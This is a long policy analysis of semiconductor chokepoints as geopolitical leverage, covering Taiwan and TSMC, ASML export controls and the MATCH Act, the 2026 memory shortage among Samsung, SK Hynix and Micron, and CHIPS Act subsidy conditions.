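Arizona is not yet that alternative. Wei said in 2025, when the plan was $165 billion, that about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually be there. The plan has since grown, which may raise that share, but 张 reports that TSMC also intends to build 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. In any case, American support for Taiwan has never depended on chips alone. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island in 1996, when TSMC was a much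 smaller company.

Pham and Scholten argue that the silicon shield theory is wrong about what protects Taiwan. They credit TSMC's dependence on Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, which an invader could not capture along with the island. They call this protection a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. If TSMC could instead make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, they say, it would be worth invading for, because China could seize the factories and run them.

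Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, similarly said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". ASML and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely if an invader takes the factories. That would strengthen the deterrent, but even without a remote shutdown, the machines would soon be of limited use to China because they would need parts and service.

Pham and Scholten give a good reason not to invade Taiwan for its factories. But China's government claims Taiwan as its territory, and it might accept losing the factories to take the island. In that case, the other chokepoints deter China only if war would make it lose something it still has. The Netherlands already bars ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so it cannot threaten to stop those sales. It can still threaten to withhold older machines and the service for them.

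For this reason, Pham and Scholten criticise broad export controls, which push China to replace foreign suppliers and so reduce what it would lose in a war. They accept that a government expecting an attack soon might reasonably prefer to slow China's technological progress now. Their case for restraint assumes the danger is spread over many years.

They do not object to a TSMC factory in Arizona, because it would still depend on suppliers in several allied countries. They object to rebuilding the whole supply chain inside the United States, which would give America less reason to protect those allies. The second $250 billion in the January deal is meant to bring over the rest of the chip supply chain, a step toward what they oppose.

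China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade could stop TSMC's factories without damaging them. Pham and Scholten think chokepoints could help deter a blockade too, as long as other governments make clear which Chinese actions would bring retaliation and what China would have to undo to end it. Taiwan cannot make most of those threats itself, because the chipmaking machines, optics and software belong to companies in other countries. If Pham and Scholten are right, much of the protection people attribute to TSMC depends on decisions by the Dutch, German, Japanese and American governments.

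## Does ASML's monopoly strengthen the company, the Netherlands or the United States?

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese chipmakers wanted to buy the machines and ASML wanted to sell them, but the Dutch government blocked the sales, mainly because the United States had asked it to.

### How the restrictions spread to older machines

The American campaign began in Trump's first term. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* traces it to a National Security Council warning in late 2017 about China's progress in 5G networks, which made officials notice how much the United States relied on a few European and Asian suppliers. According to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, American officials successfully lobbied the Dutch government in 2018 and 2019 to stop ASML's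 EUV sales to China. The Dutch government let ASML's licence lapse in 2019 and did not issue another.

American officials had to persuade the Dutch because they could not forbid the sale themselves. At the time, US rules covered a foreign-made machine going to China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in 2020 that officials had checked an EUV machine and found that it was below that threshold.

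The Dutch thought they had protected the rest of ASML's Chinese business. In IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, the China specialist Sanne van der Lugt says the understanding left ASML free to sell its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines because they could not make the most advanced chips. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which focus the light through a film of water. They print coarser patterns than EUV machines because their light has a longer wavelength, 193 nanometres rather than 13.5. But a factory can make finer patterns by printing repeatedly, as Huawei's supplier did for its 7-nanometre chips. Each pattern must land almost exactly on the one before, so export rules now sort immersion machines by their overlay, a measure of this alignment error.

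In October 2022, the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said that Washington could not impose such restrictions on the Netherlands, because "the Americans need us too". Two months later, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Netherlands and Japan. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses public records and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what followed.

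| Machines | American step | Dutch step |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Lobbying in 2018 and 2019 | Withheld the licence from 2019 |
| Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less | Deal of January 2023 | Required licences under a rule of June 2023 |
| Two of those models, which ASML already had licences to ship | Complaints in late 2023 | Partly revoked the licences in January 2024 |
| Immersion machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres | Claimed authority over them in October 2023, if they were for advanced chips | Took over the licensing in September 2024 |
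| All immersion machines, and the servicing of machines in some Chinese factories | A bill before Congress in December 2026 | Opposes it |

The January 2024 revocation followed a burst of shipments. In September 2023 the Dutch government had issued licences that let ASML keep delivering restricted machines until the new year, and ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, raised the shipments with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. Dylan reports that the number of machines had surprised the Dutch government too.

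In September 2024 the Netherlands regained some formal control when ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to sell two of its less precise models. But the Dutch rule copied the American one, and Washington could take back the decision if the Dutch relaxed their rule.

### What China was worth to ASML

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
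| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | About 36% |
| 2025 | Nearly a third |
| 2026 | About 20% (ASML's forecast) |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Dylan, and the 2024 figure comes from ASML's accounts. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a press estimate for 2025. Some of the figures count only machines and others include servicing, so differences of a few points mean little.

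China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, while governments were tightening restrictions. Chinese factories had good reason to buy early. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill once customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Either way, a widely expected restriction earned ASML money and left China with more machines.

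By 2026, ASML needed China less. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that demand for AI chips lifted third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion and net profit to €5 billion, from €2.1 billion a year earlier. If China accounted for 20% of sales, it would bring in about €9 billion a year at that rate. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that the bill in Congress puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, which would be most of ASML's Chinese business. That would be a large loss, but a company growing this fast can probably use some of the same factory capacity to supply other customers.

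### Why American rules reach a Dutch machine

ASML got its monopoly partly from the United States. After Congress cut funding for EUV research at the Department of Energy in 1996, the American chipmaker Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. Intel wanted more than one company to build the machines. Trade tensions with Japan ruled out Nikon and Canon, so ASML joined and received a licence to use the results. In 2001, it bought the other licensed manufacturer, Silicon Valley Group. According to Dylan, ASML became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

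The same history gives the US government leverage over ASML. The company still uses the licence, and its largest research base outside Europe is Silicon Valley Group's former site in Connecticut. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose. The Netherlands could not take over these operations by passing a law, and ASML would need many years to rebuild them in Europe.

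American officials also changed the rule that had stopped them in 2019. In October 2023, they lowered the threshold for American content in the less precise immersion machines from 25% to zero, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under American rules. When they extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, they exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The exemption was a reward for cooperating and also a warning, because the United States could withdraw it.

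### What ASML could get from the Dutch government

ASML has had more success with its own government on other matters. After the anti-immigration Party for Freedom won the election of November 2023, parliament backed limits on foreign students and a cut to a tax break for skilled migrants. About 40% of ASML's employees in the Netherlands came from abroad. Wennink said the company would go somewhere it could grow if it could not get the people it needed in the Netherlands.

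In March 2024, the government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, technical education and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters. It later softened the cut to the tax break. ASML agreed with the city on plans for a second campus with room for 20,000 workers.

Wennink's threat was credible because ASML could have expanded in another country without moving its existing buildings. The government stood to lose jobs, taxes and orders for other companies. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The package also paid for things the region needed anyway, so few people had reason to oppose it.

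The same threat was of little use against export controls, because an ASML factory in France or Germany would still depend on the light source from San Diego, and the United States would press the French or German government instead. ASML could warn officials about lost revenue and explain what each machine could do, and the Dutch relied on its technical knowledge. Dylan's interviewees said the company and the government joined calls together and negotiated with the Americans side by side.

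ASML and the Dutch government did not have identical interests. One American official recalled that when he and his colleagues criticised the shipments of late 2023, Wennink blamed the Dutch government. Rutte reportedly reprimanded him in person. TechSpot reported that Wennink, after leaving ASML in 2024, complained in a radio interview that arguments about the restrictions were based on ideology instead of facts. He had spent a decade running a company that wanted to sell the machines, but he was right that the facts ASML presented had not settled the matter.

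### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan, a scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether a chokepoint gives a middle-sized country leverage over a great power. ASML seemed the best possible case, because if the Netherlands could not use it to change American decisions, a country with a weaker position would be unlikely to succeed. Dylan interviewed senior former Dutch and American officials who had taken part in the talks over immersion machines between 2022 and 2024.

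Interviewees thought the Netherlands would not have imposed its controls when it did without American pressure. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one American interviewee called the rule a "pistol on the table". When asked why they had held back, the Americans mostly mentioned the Biden administration's commitment to its allies. Some also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their machines. None gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason, and several regretted not pushing harder or sooner.

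Dylan therefore concludes that ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage by itself. To have leverage over a larger country, a middle power would need to control a chokepoint that the larger country cannot easily replace, lose less than that country if it cut off supply, and withstand any retaliation, including in finance or defence. The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. If it blocked exports of EUV machines, Intel and TSMC could not expand as planned, but ASML would lose its main customers and perhaps its American parts. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for much of its defence.

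The study is a preview of a longer paper and does not give the number of people interviewed. Former officials may misremember their reasons, and Americans who now wish they had been tougher may play down how much they once worried about the Dutch reaction. The Netherlands also never openly threatened to withhold machines, so the interviews cannot show how Washington would have responded if it had.

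The reasons the Americans gave could also be evidence of Dutch influence. If Washington held back to keep an ally's goodwill, the Dutch had something it wanted other than ASML's machines. Interviewees credited Dutch influence partly to a small group of expert officials and to the personal attention of Rutte and his security adviser. Their expertise and attention would have mattered much less if ASML had been an ordinary company, because the Americans would have had little to discuss with them.

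### Did the Netherlands have a voice?

Some evidence suggests that ASML's monopoly strengthened the Netherlands. In *Managing dual-use technology in an era of great power competition*, Grimberg (2026) points out that the United States could not create a chokepoint against China without its allies. American companies make no lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so a purely American ban would have left Chinese factories free to buy the most important tool. Grimberg also argues that ASML's position and technical knowledge helped the Dutch government, and that sovereign countries can still make their own decisions.

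The United States seems to have made concessions to get Dutch help. Its controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers first, and Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, called them a "down payment" that showed allies the United States would accept losses too. The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories make up for the lack of EUV.

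But Dylan doubts that this was a real concession, because Washington would not have adopted the controls unless it expected them to slow China down. The two governments had also agreed the timetable for the Dutch rule in advance, so the delay is weaker evidence of bargaining than it seems. The Dutch may still have asked for a slow timetable. ASML benefited a good deal from the delay, which it used to ship machines.

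The Netherlands may have found American pressure useful. When the United States claimed authority over the less precise machines in October 2023, the Dutch could tell Beijing that the decision was not theirs. That might protect Dutch companies from retaliation, but if the Dutch government presents itself as powerless, it will find it harder to demand concessions for its cooperation.

On the direction of policy, the evidence mostly supports the view that the Netherlands carried out American decisions. From 2019 to 2024, each new Dutch restriction on ASML's lithography machines followed an American request or rule, and none went further than Washington wanted. The Dutch had some influence over when the restrictions began, which machines they covered at first and who issued the licences.

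### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon reduce that influence. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. As introduced, the *MATCH Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they missed the deadline, American agencies would have to impose the controls themselves.

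The bill covers every immersion machine, however imprecise. It would also extend American jurisdiction to foreign equipment that contains any controlled American content, or any chip presumably designed or made with American technology. A lithography machine contains many chips, so ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its American lasers. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would let ASML keep supplying TSMC's plant in Nanjing.

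Servicing may matter more than new sales, because China has already bought so many machines. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Both companies keep engineers at their customers' factories full time to adjust machines and replace worn parts. The MATCH Act's definition of servicing also includes software updates, training and remote advice. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending this work could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

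ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect at first, because most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to get. The lasers in immersion machines wear out, and they usually come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Chinese suppliers might replace some of them, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts. Nobody seems to know how long the machines would keep running, and that would depend partly on whether officials stopped the laser makers as well as ASML.

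Negotiators in Congress have since weakened the bill. AllMind's *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking* reports that they dropped several broad restrictions on equipment but kept the one on immersion machines throughout China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, instead of being completely banned from servicing them. Dutch lobbying may have contributed to these changes, but American equipment makers had their own reasons to want a narrower bill.

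On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal, Scott was the last congressional leader whose approval was needed. Semafor had reported in August that the White House opposed the bill and two other chip bills. ChinaTalk says the bill would make the controls almost permanent, though the original text would expire after five years.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October that the bill would make Chinese companies develop competing machines faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but ASML has more to lose from a Chinese competitor than Congress does.

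In mid-2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any part designed specially for one, and that it could account for every machine through remote monitoring, as Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* notes that Lutnick had given ASML no evidence, despite repeated requests. ASML's answer is easier to believe than a similar one from Nvidia would be, because ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year and its own engineers install them.

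### What could the Dutch do about it?

The Dutch government has objected loudly but has not threatened to withhold anything. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that he had gone to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, and on the same trip signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains. Joining the pact may have won him a hearing, but it also suggested that the Netherlands would keep cooperating whatever happened to the bill.

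Europeans have defeated this kind of American rule before. In 1982, Ronald Reagan's administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the United States dropped the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the Dutch case is weaker, because Europe saw the pipeline as important to its energy security, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. ASML also needs a continuing supply of American parts to make its machines, so an order from The Hague to ignore Washington could put its whole business at risk.

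The Netherlands would be in a stronger position with the rest of the EU behind it. Bradford and colleagues write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage" in the chip supply chain, but they expect the EU to rely mostly on national measures. A 2023 law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU restrict trade and investment with a country that uses economic pressure to change a member's policy. A large majority of member governments would have to agree to use it, and some have much less at stake in ASML than the Dutch do.

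The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that allies should agree on export controls. Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. Congress could also pass the bill in December.

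## Do memory makers gain power when memory is scarce?

Only ASML sells EUV machines, so a chipmaker in a dispute with it has no other supplier. Nvidia, by contrast, can buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, so in an ordinary year it could respond to one supplier's demands by ordering more from the other two. In 2026 none of the three had much spare supply. Han (2026) reported in June that the shortage had spread from HBM to virtually every kind of memory (*Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*).

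### Where the money came from

The DRAM revenue figures in the table come from 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, and the HBM shares come from Counterpoint Research. NAND flash is memory that keeps its data when the power is off.

| Company | Home state | DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | HBM share, second quarter of 2026 | Main plants in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | $72.8 billion | 33% | NAND in Xi'an |
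| SK Hynix | South Korea | $55.3 billion | 50% | DRAM in Wuxi, NAND in Dalian |
| Micron | United States | $39.8 billion | 18% | Packaging in Xi'an |

SK Hynix may already have lost its lead in HBM. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). SK Hynix had trouble getting customers to approve its newest generation, HBM4, and switched some of the idle capacity to ordinary DRAM.

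That switch cost it little. SK Hynix's revenue for the quarter was 104.6 trillion won, or about $79 billion, so if Bernstein is right, HBM brought in only about a tenth of it. Most of the rest came from ordinary memory, which is easier to make and which nobody had thought of as a chokepoint.

High prices for ordinary memory also strengthened the suppliers' position against Nvidia. Micron has said that a gigabit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabit of standard server memory. 凤凰网 reports that the average price of DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, so HBM has to sell for roughly $5.70 per gigabit to bring in as much per wafer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 for HBM4 in 2027. The comparison is rough, partly because the DRAM average includes HBM, but it suggests that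 a memory maker could refuse Nvidia's price and earn as much by selling ordinary memory to other customers.

HBM prices were slow to reflect this. They were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because the older generation was getting cheaper and HBM4 was late. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* forecast a sharp rise in 2027 as HBM caught up with ordinary memory.

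### What SK Hynix could demand from its customers

SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, compared with TSMC's 58.7%, although TSMC is far harder to replace. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

SK Hynix also got customers to commit for years. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that the company had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the main cloud companies. The agreements usually last five years, set a price range, and require a deposit. They cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Managers said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029, counting deals still being negotiated, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply.

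Scarcity even affected the design of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly lowered its speed requirement for HBM4 and moved some orders from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight. SK Hynix's managers, who did not name the customer, said that shorter stacks let a buyer spread a limited supply of memory over more accelerators.

The contracts also restrain the seller. TrendForce estimates that long-term agreements cap prices on about half of all DRAM purchases, which is one reason it expected prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter. A company that has promised five years of deliveries and taken a deposit for them also cannot easily threaten to stop deliveries.

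SK Hynix had good reason to accept less than it could charge at the peak, because memory shortages tend to end in gluts. It told investors on 28 October that this shortage would probably last until 2030. In November, however, NAND prices fell across all product lines, and TrendForce forecast that NAND supply would exceed demand in 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. DRAM prices were still rising, but memory makers' leverage, unlike ASML's, depends on a shortage and may disappear within months.

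### The ban on selling HBM to China

In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea with American tools. The rule covers memory stacks that can move more than 2 gigabytes of data per second for each square millimetre of their area, and BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. The rule left out memory already mounted beside a processor, so Korean HBM could still reach China inside Nvidia's H20 whenever Washington allowed sales of the H20 there.

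Samsung had the most to lose from export controls. SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia, but Samsung was struggling to get Nvidia's approval and relied more on Chinese buyers. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese buyers had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. In January 2025, Samsung told investors that export controls would hold back its HBM sales.

By 2026, Samsung lost little by obeying the ban, because any stack it could not sell in China had a buyer elsewhere. This is the case in the bargaining example where the seller loses nothing when the state refuses a licence. The shortage therefore protected Samsung's profits from the ban, but it also gave the company less reason to fight for the Chinese market.

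The loss hurt China more. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal, although two South Korean companies made most of the world's HBM.

### Permission that expires every year

The Korean companies' factories in China gave Washington more direct leverage over the companies. By common estimates, these plants make a third or more of Samsung's NAND and of SK Hynix's DRAM, and they run largely on American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, it exempted the plants for a year. In 2023 it gave both companies "validated end user" status, which let suppliers ship approved tools to the plants indefinitely.

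The Commerce Department withdrew that status at the end of 2025, along with TSMC's for its plant in Nanjing, and called such permissions a "Biden-era loophole". Annual licences replaced it, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. They limit quantities and do not cover equipment for expanding a plant or upgrading its technology. Both companies received their 2026 licences in the last days of December 2025.

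Under the old system, an official who wanted to pressure Samsung had to revoke a permission, give notice and defend the decision, but now the official only has to let a licence expire. Samsung must reapply each autumn, when Washington may want something else from it or from South Korea. It must also list the equipment it will need over the following year, from which American officials can learn a good deal about what it plans to make.

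As of early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence to maintain its Dalian plant, according to *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). The timing of the 2026 licences suggests that a late answer would be normal. But a factory orders parts months ahead, so late licences make planning harder even if they always arrive.

Repeated threats may also change what the companies do. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that Samsung and SK Hynix were raising their equipment spending in China through 2027 even as access to Western tools became less predictable. They may have wanted to install as much equipment as possible while they could, as Chinese factories did with ASML's machines.

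It is unclear how these upgrades fit with a licence that excludes upgrading. Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026) relays Samsung's statement that it was modernising its plant in close cooperation with Washington. The difference between maintaining a production line and improving it is partly a matter of judgement, since a replacement machine is often better than the old one. The companies therefore depend on officials both to grant a licence and to decide what it allows.

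### A factory in New York for a licence in Dalian

In 2026, SK Hynix offered to invest in the United States in exchange for permission to ship American tools to its factory in Dalian, China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time, but made the first plant conditional on that permission. SK Hynix had agreed in 2020 to buy the Dalian factory and Intel's storage business from Intel for $9 billion, and had taken over the factory shortly before the export controls began.

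SK Hynix argued that it would only be filling an empty cleanroom, not building a new factory, and that the extra output would help pay for the New York project. Its need for the money is doubtful. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company earned more in one quarter than the two plants would cost, and planned to return about 100 trillion won, or $75 billion, to its shareholders for the year. It did have large investments to make in South Korea, and it may have wanted Solidigm to cover its own costs. But the condition looks at least partly like an attempt to use the factory as leverage.

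Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, met Solidigm's executives in late August and seemed eager to make the investment work. The company then met with the department nearly ten times and drafted several versions of its applications. In late October, Kessler still said the United States did not want to send China more tools for upgrading or expanding plants, but he never formally refused. The Treasury, which would have had to waive separate restrictions on investment in China, said it would wait for Commerce.

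On 4 December, Solidigm dropped the New York plan. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that the Dalian licences had still not been granted, and the governor's office blamed the Trump administration. One of Reuters' sources also pointed to the weakening NAND market, so Solidigm might have dropped the plan even with a licence. The scandal over Jensen Huang had also made it a bad month to request technology for China.

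SK Hynix could carry out its threat because no law required it to build in New York, but doing so did not get it the licence. Washington lost the factory and its jobs, but it apparently wanted to limit Chinese production as an end in itself, in which case the company had little to offer. Washington might have answered differently if the company had been proposing an HBM plant while Nvidia was rationing HBM.

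### China's restriction on Micron

In May 2023, China's internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Many saw this as retaliation for American chip controls. Micron was a convenient target because memory was in surplus and Chinese buyers could replace its chips with Samsung's or SK Hynix's.

Micron said in June 2023 that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. Those at-risk sales made up a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. At 12%, for example, the loss would have been about $1.9 billion a year on its revenue at the time. Micron promised to invest 4.3 billion yuan, about $600 million, in its packaging plant in Xi'an, but this did not get the restriction lifted. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron would stop selling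 server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered, but would keep supplying Chinese carmakers and phone makers.

A loss of $1.9 billion equals about four days of Micron's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Beijing could hurt Micron by refusing to buy its chips when memory was plentiful, but in a shortage Micron would mostly sell those chips to other customers. Refusing to buy during a shortage would also hurt China more, because its companies would have to find replacements from suppliers that were already sold out or from domestic ones such as CXMT.

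In a shortage, a memory maker can replace a lost buyer, but it cannot replace Applied Materials or Lam Research if it loses its annual licence for American tools. High memory prices make a stopped machine more costly, because every wafer it fails to produce would have sold for more.

### Seoul between its companies and two governments

South Korea's government wants to protect its chipmakers, on which the economy depends heavily. Semiconductors made up about a fifth of exports in 2024, before chip prices rose sharply. The government also relies on the United States for defence and remembers how China punished South Korea in 2017 for hosting an American missile-defence system. Chinese authorities closed most of the shops in China run by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land for the system.

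South Korea has usually tried to avoid choosing between the United States and China. In April 2023, before Beijing's decision on Micron, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling any gap Micron left in China. A Korean official said the following month that the companies would decide for themselves. This kept Seoul out of the dispute, but it also gave up a chance to ask either side for something in return.

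Beijing continues to look for chances to draw Korean chipmakers away from Washington. After the first reports of trouble over Dalian, the state-run Global Times urged them to resist American pressure. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, thinks Beijing's complaint was self-serving but had some merit, because Washington asks these companies to invest in America while restricting the Chinese plants that earn them money.

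Washington, not Seoul, brought up memory in trade talks. In a deal announced in November 2025, Washington promised that South Korean chips would face tariffs no worse than Taiwan's. Two months later, Lutnick said that memory makers could either build in America or pay a 100% tariff. Seoul does not appear to have threatened to withhold HBM in response, though the two companies under its jurisdiction supplied about 83% of the market. Its most visible intervention of the year was over a plan to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange, which South Korean authorities worried would harm SK Hynix's shareholders. The company put the plan on hold in October, blaming market conditions.

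South Korea is in much the same position as the Netherlands. A threat from Seoul would have been hard to believe because, if the government had carried it out, Samsung and SK Hynix would have lost their best customers and risked losing American tools both at home and in China. The government would also have put its alliance with the United States at risk.

### Do three suppliers weaken one another?

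When memory is plentiful, competition among the three suppliers weakens each of them, because a buyer can move its orders to another within about a year. In a shortage, each can act almost as though it were the only supplier, because the others have nothing left to sell.

Memory makers could demand even more by acting together, but antitrust law restricts this. Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paid $300 million. Hynix (now SK Hynix) paid $185 million, and Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. A government can tell several suppliers to cut off the same customer, as in the economists' model of joint threats, but companies that agreed to do this on their own might be committing a crime.

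Competition among memory makers can weaken a government that has authority only over the companies based in its country, but it does little to weaken one that controls something they all need. Jurisdiction over Micron alone would give Washington control over only 18% of the HBM market, and Seoul could not be sure of cutting off a buyer that Micron was willing to supply. But all three HBM makers use American equipment, which is why the December 2024 ban could cover the whole market.

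The shortage does mean that using that control would do more harm to American companies. If Washington let the licence for Wuxi lapse, the plant's output would eventually fall, reducing the world's supply of DRAM. American cloud companies, already spending almost half of their capital budgets on memory, would have to bid against one another for what was left, and SK Hynix could recover part of its loss by charging them more for the chips it makes in South Korea.

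## What do subsidies, tariffs and government shareholdings buy a state?

Washington could refuse SK Hynix a licence for its plant in Dalian, but it could not make the company build a factory in New York. To get a factory, a government has to make it worth building. Since 2022, the United States has paid chip companies to build, threatened tariffs on those that don't, and become one of Intel's largest shareholders.

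### The conditions on CHIPS Act grants

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for American chip factories. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of a company's investment in such a factory, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Companies that qualify for the credit can claim it, but the Commerce Department negotiated each grant and could ask for more in return. By the end of 2024, it had agreed to give Intel up to $7.9 billion, TSMC $6.6 billion, Micron $6.2 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion.

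For ten years, a company that takes a grant may not expand an advanced factory in China by more than 5%, or a factory for older chips by more than 10%. It may build a new factory for older chips there only if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in China. It must also avoid joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations. If it breaks these rules, the US Commerce Department can claw back the entire grant. South Korea asked for a 10% limit on advanced factories too. Commerce refused, but dropped a proposed $100,000 cap on individual investments in Chinese capacity.

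Companies that received more than $150 million also had to give the government part of the excess if a project earned much more cash than they had forecast. The government's share was capped at 75% of the grant, which for Intel would have been about $5.9 billion.

The clawback poses little threat to the richest companies. Samsung's whole grant equals about six days of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC's grant equals about 13 days of its total revenue. The annual licences for American tools restrain their Chinese factories far more, because the companies can afford to repay a grant but the factories cannot run without spare parts.

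Officials have more leverage before they pay. Samsung's grant shrank from a provisional $6.4 billion after the company scaled back its plans in Texas. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* reports that Intel had been promised up to $11 billion, including money for a military programme, but had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025. The Trump administration then held back the rest to renegotiate.

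### Governments that bid for the same factories

Other governments want chip factories too, which lets companies shop around.

| Government | Main support | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Up to 1.2 trillion yen (about $8 billion) for two TSMC-led factories in Kumamoto; about 2.9 trillion yen planned for Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry | At least ten years of production from the Kumamoto factories; a veto over major decisions at Rapidus |
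| South Korea | A package of 33 trillion won (about $23 billion), much of it loans; tax credits of 20% for large companies | Mainly investment in South Korea |
| European Union | A plan to raise €43 billion of public and private money; up to €5 billion of German aid for a TSMC-led factory in Dresden | Priority for European orders in a supply crisis |

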